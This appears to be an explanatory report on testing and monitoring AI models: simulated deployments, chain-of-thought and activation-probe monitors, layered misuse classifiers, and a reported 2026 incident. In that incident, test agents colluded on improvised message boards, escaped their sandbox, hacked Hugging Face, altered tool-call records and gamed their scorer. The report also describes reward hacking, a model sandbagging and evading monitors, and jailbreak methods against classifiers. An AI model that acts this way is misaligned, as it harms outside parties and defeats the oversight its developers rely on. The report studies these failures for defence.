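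The same doubt applies to newer models and to apparent progress in safety training. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI, working with Apollo, trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and cut their rate from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted this result.

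Deployment simulation avoids part of the problem by removing most of the clues, so testers don't have to rely on the model to state its suspicions. But some judgments still require a readable chain of thought. For example, a judge can tell that a model is deliberately inventing a fact if the model writes in its reasoning that the fact isn't true.

### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, but an agent's work also depends on files, websites and databases that may have changed since. If the furniture shop replayed a refund request with its real tools, it might pay the customer twice. Without any tools, the agent couldn't look up the order.

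OpenAI's solution is to have another language model write the result each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, took over from GPT-5.4, while another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

The simulator could use four sources. It had the original session, so it could return the same result when GPT-5.5 made the same request as GPT-5.4. This was less useful when GPT-5.5 took a very different approach. The simulator also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands safely. It could look up how tools had responded in other sessions, and it had read-only access to some network services.

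To measure realism, the team gave a model based on GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra sources and 49.5% of the time with all four, so with all four it could hardly tell the endings apart. The team had refined the simulator against this model over eight rounds, though it also improved the model's instructions. A more capable model might still notice differences.

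When GPT-5.4 repeated work from its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, just about within the margin of error. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but these rates were forecasts. The sessions also came from a subset for which OpenAI had kept the full state of the code, and a developer would often have less information about its customers' work.

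### Public conversations for outside testers

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 of these chats and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehaviour.

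The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with about 50% for guessing. That is useful for an outsider with no other usage data, but it isn't accurate enough to choose confidently between two similar models.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added o3 and GPT-5 to the three models that Williams and colleagues had analysed, which is why the two sets of figures differ. For misaligned behaviour, Sheahan and Carroll found an average error of a factor of 3.6 when the judge could read the chain of thought and 4.0 when it couldn't. Williams and colleagues had found 2.5 and 3.1. Outsiders usually can't see the full reasoning, and both analyses suggest that this makes their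 forecasts somewhat worse on average. The loss of accuracy was much larger for some behaviours, especially concealed uncertainty.

Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the rate in real use. So old chats can reveal a fault that didn't exist when people wrote them.

It was much less reliable for the six behaviours most closely related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. This figure can't be on the same scale as the average of 3.6, because that average covers eight misaligned behaviours, including these six. It describes "raw" errors, so a few extreme cases may have inflated it. Still, WildChat seems a poor substitute for agents' traffic, since about two-thirds of the sampled chats had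 no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. A judge based on GPT-5.4 flagged replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published comparison based on Petri, the auditing tool that tests models in invented scenarios. The two comparisons ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

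This is surprising because Petri tests for serious failures, such as deception or undermining oversight, and WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Perhaps models that behave well in everyday conversations also tend to behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores might depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly, in which case the agreement would show little about serious failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

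They also had to infer some model names in the Petri comparison from release dates, and their judge may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge, based on o3, produced almost the same ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### Simulated customers at Nubank

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests the agents that help customers in Brazil with their bank cards. A simulator called Snowglobe invents customers with different goals and ways of writing. Each customer responds to what the agent says, so the conversation can continue for many turns. The simulator also makes up the result whenever the agent uses a tool that could change a real account.

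Simulating customers lets Nubank test situations that don't appear in its old conversations, but the simulated customers are less realistic. 89.0% of real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Seven experts read 100 conversations with the tool calls removed and correctly identified 35 of the 50 simulated ones and 42 of the 50 real ones.

Nubank mainly wants to know whether a new version is better than the current one, so it doesn't need exact failure rates. Across four versions of its card-delivery agent, the simulation ranked the best and worst correctly but reversed the two in the middle. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high, but with only four versions, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

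The live results are more persuasive. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with 29 configurations, Nubank chose a version based on the open-weight model Qwen3.5. In the simulation, this version had failed to retrieve information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the current model, so Nubank improved the instructions before any customer used it. In a live trial, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person then rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

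The trial shows that Nubank chose a good replacement, but not whether the company would have found one without simulation. Invented tool results also can't reveal faults in the real systems behind the tools. If the furniture shop's payment system sometimes issued the same refund twice, the shop's agent could still pass every simulated conversation.

### Failures too rare to replay

Suppose a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in every 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and the auditor would still have to notice it. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method couldn't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Finding no cases in a sample only puts an upper limit on the rate.

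Larger simulations would help, but they take more computing power, and every reply has to be judged. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimate for this deliberate bias. This is more efficient if the developer can guess which conversations are risky, but it could still miss a failure caused by an innocent-looking message.

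Even a very large sample of old conversations would leave out requests that nobody had a reason to make before. If the furniture shop lets its new agent change delivery addresses, last month's emails won't include attempts to abuse that ability.

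## Monitoring models during training and internal use

Before any customer uses a model, it has attempted practice tasks in training, taken tests and written code for the developer's staff. The developer can record all of this work and search it for misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Some of the work can also do damage, because the model may be using real tools on the developer's network.

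### What a developer can watch

The fullest record of a training attempt is its transcript, which contains the task, the model's reasoning, each tool call with its result, and the final score. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. The agent got the original through a flaw in the setup and copied it. Anyone who checked only the score would have missed the cheating, because the copy was scored as a success. The copy also earned a reward, so training made this kind of cheating more likely.

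Agents in training and testing usually work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The developer can log the network connections an agent attempts, the software it downloads and the passwords or keys it uses. These logs rarely show why the agent acted, but they are useful even if the agent never writes down its intentions.

When employees use an agent for hours, the problem may be a sequence of actions rather than any single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and the company paused access. In one case, the model took a series of steps to get around an automated scanner. This purpose appeared in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, but OpenAI notes that each step could look acceptable on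 its own.

OpenAI restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows the whole session. IT Brief reports that it can pause the session if the model seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. At the furniture shop, a monitor that checks one action at a time might approve a new email address for a customer, a new delivery address, and then a refund to a new card. If all three came within a minute, a monitor that follows the whole session could detect that somebody is taking over the customer's account.

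### From a log entry to a stopped run

Suppose the developer of the shop's model is training the next version on invented support tickets, and the model discovers that it can edit the file that counts closed tickets. Under the procedure that OpenAI adopted after the July incident, the response would go like this:

1. Software logs the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.
2. A second model reads the log and looks for signs of cheating, deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around a safeguard. It flags the edit.
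3. The system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of the flag.
4. If the alert is among the most severe, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages someone at any hour of the day. That person can end the run.
5. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

Editing a ticket count would probably not be severe enough to trigger the last two steps, but trying to reach the developer's password store would be. OpenAI is also working on software that would automatically stop a test if nobody answers the page.

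The last step may matter most, because it requires staff to pause the run when they are unsure. Without such a rule, they can keep the run going while they look for more evidence, and they may prefer to, because pausing an expensive run over a false alarm is embarrassing.

Even if everyone meets both 30-minute targets, up to an hour can pass between the flag and the pause. In the July incident, an agent shared stolen credentials with the other agents 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak. OpenAI avoids this delay in Codex with an optional reviewer, a second model that checks any tool call needing special permissions before the call runs. The reviewer can block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

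False alarms limit how many alerts staff can investigate. OpenAI's later review of its models covered millions of attempts from training and testing. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless attempt in 1,000, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 false alarms, which would take 500 hours to review at 30 minutes each. OpenAI's report on the incident gives no false positive rate for its monitors. A developer can reduce the workload by paging staff only for the clearest cases, but then it will miss more of the less obvious ones.

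Monitors also miss problems in runs they don't cover. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its largest reinforcement-learning runs and a "significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents before July, but they did not cover the tests in which the incident began.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its released products have, to measure the most the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

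OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They left messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways onto the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

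OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first message for other agents | OpenAI reports no response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but let the run continue |
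| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access and took the service offline; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8 | Returned to the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
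| July 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they first extracted credentials from its servers. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible. The alert on July 19 was about unusual activity on OpenAI's network, so OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had stayed off that network.

Hugging Face had good records of the intrusion but couldn't tell whose agents were involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

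OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The companies linked the attack to OpenAI three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

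Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on July 19, more than five and a half hours after the security alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

### Why earlier alerts did not stop the agents

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On June 27, the staff who investigated the network scan did work out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

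OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so network scanning looked like part of the task. The same scan by the furniture shop's customer-service agent would have been alarming. In a hacking test, a monitor needs an exact list of the computers the agent may attack, because the techniques alone don't show whether an attack is allowed.

By July 5, OpenAI had much stronger evidence, including unauthorised administrator accounts. Another team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about it or understand its importance. The leaders treated the problem as a compromised server. Their repairs blocked known weaknesses, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. The agents then went back to tasks they couldn't solve and were on the internet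 again within about a day.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their test scores, so a person comparing results would not have noticed it either. Within hours of setting up the July message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

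After the attack, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe restricted parts of the environment had become more common as the run went on. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had also increased. If OpenAI had measured this trend sooner, it might have isolated the model more carefully before giving it a hacking test.

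### Would a chain-of-thought monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about the attack in their reasoning, which would have given a monitor something to flag. One wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued. Another described the activity as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and refused to join in.

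However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, and catching the same behaviour in old transcripts is much easier than catching something unfamiliar. Paging staff would also have helped only if they had acted on the alert, and in June they investigated an alert and let the run continue.

Nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's claim. Outside investigators Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and were unpaid, apart from free use of its models for the analysis. But the agreed scope covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say the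 text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Their investigation also shows how hard it is to review agents' work on this scale. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

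GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they noticed no case of this. The errors they did find are still worrying for a developer that wants one model to monitor another, because a live monitor has to judge a run in progress, without weeks of follow-up questions.

At least 96 of the transcripts also contained altered tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the agent ran another. The alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the team might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use different logs from those OpenAI gave the investigators.

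The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. They suggest one possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to take into account who reads it.

### Why training against a monitor can hide a problem

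Lowering a model's reward each time a monitor catches it planning to cheat can make the monitor useless. Suppose the model can honestly solve 40% of the practice tickets, but can also mark any ticket as solved without doing the work. It earns one point for each closed ticket, and the developer takes the point away if the model mentions cheating in its reasoning.

| What the model does | Average reward per ticket |
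|---|---|
| Solves the tickets it can and leaves the rest open | 0.4 |
| Cheats on every ticket and mentions it in its reasoning | 0 |
| Cheats on every ticket without mentioning it | 1 |

The penalty removes the reward for open cheating, but silent cheating still gets more reward than honest work. If the model happens to try silent cheating during training, reinforcement learning will make it more common. The monitor's flags will then disappear, and the developer may think the problem is solved. The model might instead settle on honest work, but the developer can't tell from the monitor which of the two has happened.

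A safer approach is to keep the monitor out of the reward and use its flags to find faults in the training tasks. Here, the developer could have the scorer check whether the customer's problem was solved, so that cheating with an empty ticket gets no reward, whatever the model writes. The fix may be incomplete, but the monitor can still help find the next fault.

OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that it accidentally did so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful to monitors, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough of this grading would make a model's reasoning less informative.

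The distinction may be hard to maintain. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders can reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible, which would have helped with ExploitGym. But a model that learns to make its actions look better to a grader might also reveal less in its reasoning, even if the grader never reads that reasoning.

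### Pauses and new controls

After July 19, OpenAI first had to find and stop everything that ran on the research model. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version still in light use. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the incident and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. On August 26, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

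OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use, including everyday work by staff. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it, and that the company also monitors customers' tool use with Astra for signs that the model itself is misbehaving.

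Other new controls don't depend on what a model writes. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task should touch. A tripwire could be a fake password left in a sandbox that triggers an alert if an agent tries to use it. Tripwires should cause few false alarms, but they can't detect an agent that never touches one. OpenAI is also having its own models regularly attack its research network to check that the barriers still hold.

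Leaving more of the ordinary safeguards on would have helped too. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers, although it comes from OpenAI's own early experiments. A developer testing a model's maximum ability may still want to remove those safeguards, and must then rely much more on isolation and monitoring.

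Other developers face a similar risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR reached this view before the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also note that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards.

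### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning

OpenAI made chain-of-thought monitoring a larger part of its defences just as it released a model that was harder to monitor, GPT-6 Astra. At the release on September 3, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there.

Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, distinguishes two kinds of test. In one, OpenAI doesn't intervene in the model's behaviour and checks whether its reasoning reveals misconduct. In the other, OpenAI gives the model an incentive to evade the monitor. Monitorability fell even in the tests without that incentive. The Stack reports that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context.

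When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Gizmodo reports that in one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If a model has to work through a long, complicated sabotage plan in writing, the monitor can read that reasoning, but the model may be able to do something simple without writing any of it down. This limit is only partly reassuring, because a simple action, such as deleting a file or approving a false refund, can do serious harm. The limit could also weaken as models learn to do more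 without written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra partly because its evaluations showed it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. In one simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This probably reflects some real improvement, but if the monitors relied on the model's reasoning, a model that wrote less about its misconduct would also receive fewer flags. The comparison would be more convincing if it counted only harmful actions that a judge could recognise without reading the reasoning.

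People inside and outside OpenAI are worried about the trend. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reports. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, such monitoring will very probably no longer do what developers are asking of it. OpenAI says the results make it more important to develop ways to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

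Astra's design has also raised concern because it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers several times before producing each token. This lets the model do more of its processing without writing it out as text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought open to monitoring.

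## Detecting known kinds of misuse in live traffic

Once a model is on sale, its developer has to watch for misuse by users as well as misbehaviour by the model. Nearly everyone who uses a popular model has a harmless reason, but a few people want help with a chemical weapon or a hacking attack. The developer knows roughly what such requests look like, so it can train software to recognise them. That software must use little enough computing power to check every message, and it must not flag large numbers of innocent users.

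### One request through a layered system

Suppose a stranger emails the furniture shop's agent, claims to restore old chairs, and asks which wood-treatment products give off the most poisonous gas when mixed. The shop rents its model, so the email passes through the developer's servers. A layered system there might handle it like this:

1. An activation probe scores the email while the model reads it. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the developer sets it to flag anything slightly suspicious, including this email.
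2. A stronger, more expensive classifier reads the email together with the reply, as the model writes it.
3. If the classifier's score is high enough, software stops the reply, in mid-sentence if necessary. If the score is only fairly high, the reply continues and the system logs the conversation.
4. A human reviewer reads the most serious cases, along with other recent conversations from the same account. Somebody who really restores chairs has probably asked about varnish and sandpaper too.
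5. The reviewer or a manager decides what to do about the account. They can leave it alone, send a warning, ban it or, in rare cases, call the police.

Each step costs more per case than the one before, so it should handle far fewer cases. Mistakes also become more serious at later steps. A customer whose reply stops halfway can rephrase the question, but a mistaken report to the police could send officers to an innocent person's home. The developer therefore needs much better evidence to file a report than to block a reply.

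Acting on the account is awkward in this example because it belongs to the shop. A ban would cut off all of the shop's customers, and only the shop can tell which customer sent the email.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% sounds accurate, but more than 99% of the conversations it flags are harmless:

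```
harmful conversations flagged:   0.90  × 1,000      = 900
harmless conversations flagged:  0.001 × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000
precision:                       900 / 100,900      ≈ 0.9%
```

A human reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 8,400 hours to read them all. Better recall would hardly improve the monitor's precision, which would rise to only 1% even if it caught all 1,000 harmful conversations. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision.

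The developer can instead pass the flagged conversations to a second monitor. If that monitor has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the result is much better:

```
harmful conversations left:      0.95 × 900     = 855
harmless conversations left:     0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000
precision:                       855 / 1,855    ≈ 46%
```

A reviewer could now read everything in about 155 hours. If reviewers judged 95% of harmful conversations and 95% of harmless ones correctly, they would correctly identify 812 conversations as harmful and wrongly label 50 harmless ones as harmful. Precision would be excellent, but if the developer banned every account with a conversation labeled harmful, 50 innocent people could lose their accounts.

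In practice, the second monitor will probably do worse than this. The developer may have measured its 1% false positive rate on ordinary traffic, but the harmless conversations it receives are ones the first monitor wrongly flagged. Many will come from toxicology students, crime novelists and security engineers. If both monitors were trained on similar examples, the same words will tend to cause false positives in both. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 20% of these conversations, 20,000 false positives would remain and precision would drop to 4%.

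Correlated errors slightly improve recall. The 900 harmful conversations that the first monitor caught are probably the more obvious ones, so the second monitor may keep more than 855 of them. But the 100 that the first monitor missed never reach the second.

Correlated errors are more dangerous when two safeguards are supposed to back each other up. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier that checks every reply blocks 90% of harmful answers. If their errors were independent, 1% of harmful requests would succeed, but if the same disguises fooled both, 10% would. Attackers look for disguises that fool both.

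### What each monitor reads

The monitors in such a system differ in what they can see, which largely determines what they miss.

| Monitor | What it reads | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message | A run of a separate, usually smaller model | Requests that only look harmful once the model starts to answer |
| Output classifier | The reply, without the message | A separate model that runs throughout the reply | Replies in coded language |
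| Exchange classifier | The message and the reply together | The same, but often with a larger model | Harm spread over several conversations |
| Activation probe | The main model's internal states | Close to zero | Kinds of input that were missing from its training |

A probe adds little computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) based on Google's Gemma models, a probe on a fairly large model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while running even a small model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion. However, a probe only works with the model whose internal states it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each new model.

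Users expect to see a reply as the model writes it, so the monitor has to judge it before it is complete. This makes training harder because each example has a single label for the whole exchange, and a harmful reply may open with several harmless sentences, such as advice on gloves and ventilation. A monitor that learned to treat those sentences as harmful would stop many safe replies. When training their monitor, a probe, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic therefore give most weight to the parts of the exchange that it rates as most likely to be harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

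They also average the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training. Suppose scores above zero indicate harm, and the word "poison" in some advice about storing varnish scores 8 while the 15 tokens around it each score −2. The average is about −1.4, so the reply continues. In live use, a running average serves the same purpose and uses less memory.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of a system like this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team began with a list of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, it forbids topics such as obtaining restricted chemicals and permits others, such as school chemistry. A language model without the usual safety training then wrote examples of both forbidden and permitted requests and replies. The team used software to translate and reword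 these examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, the team can change the rules and generate new examples.

For the main human trial, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions.

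However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it helped block more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human testers had attacked the prototype, not this version, so the study's best evidence of resistance to people doesn't come from the system that was practical to use.

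The trial also uncovered a fault in the software outside the classifiers, which kept sending text, up to 128 tokens, after the output classifier had flagged it. This made one tester appear to have found a universal jailbreak. Other testers mostly exploited the grader by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless, or by getting very long answers that picked up points through length alone.

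The programmer Simon Willison objected to Anthropic's target because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them. That is a reasonable defence of the target when the misuse is making chemical weapons, but not when one answer is enough, as when a fraudster gets an undeserved refund from the furniture shop.

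Anthropic later wrote that one universal jailbreak had turned up in a bug bounty, presumably in a later round.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around the earlier classifiers. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it, or have the model answer in coded language that a classifier couldn't interpret from the reply alone. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% correct to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

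The team's answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the request. That made coded language easier to spot but raised computing costs by half. To bring costs down, the team put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and finally replaced the cheap classifier with a probe. Human testers attacked each system:

| System | Serious failures found | Attempts | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Live traffic refused |
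|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight in that much detail.

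The savings in computing are large and well supported, but the evidence for better security is weaker than it looks in the table. If the new system failed as often as the earlier pair, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty rules and questions also changed between trials. No tester in the bounty fully broke the version with the low-compute classifier, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. They might be able to do the same to the final version.

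The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073%.

Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. At those rates, 100 million exchanges would lead to 5.5 million classifier checks and 50,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful, at least 49,000 of the refusals would be mistakes. Few users would notice such a low rate of interrupted replies, but banning people on that evidence alone would be indefensible.

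For the exchanges the classifier receives, the system combines its score with the probe's, giving the probe's slightly more weight. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. This suggests that using monitors with different inputs can reduce correlated errors.

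### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Probes can fail badly when live traffic differs from their training examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short messages to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with hacking attacks. But Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, such as a whole code library with a question at the end.

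A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request fills 50 tokens that score 10 each, in the middle of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each. The average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe does not flag the request.

Taking the highest score instead would find the request, but it gives a long input far more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would set off the probe about 59% of the time. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

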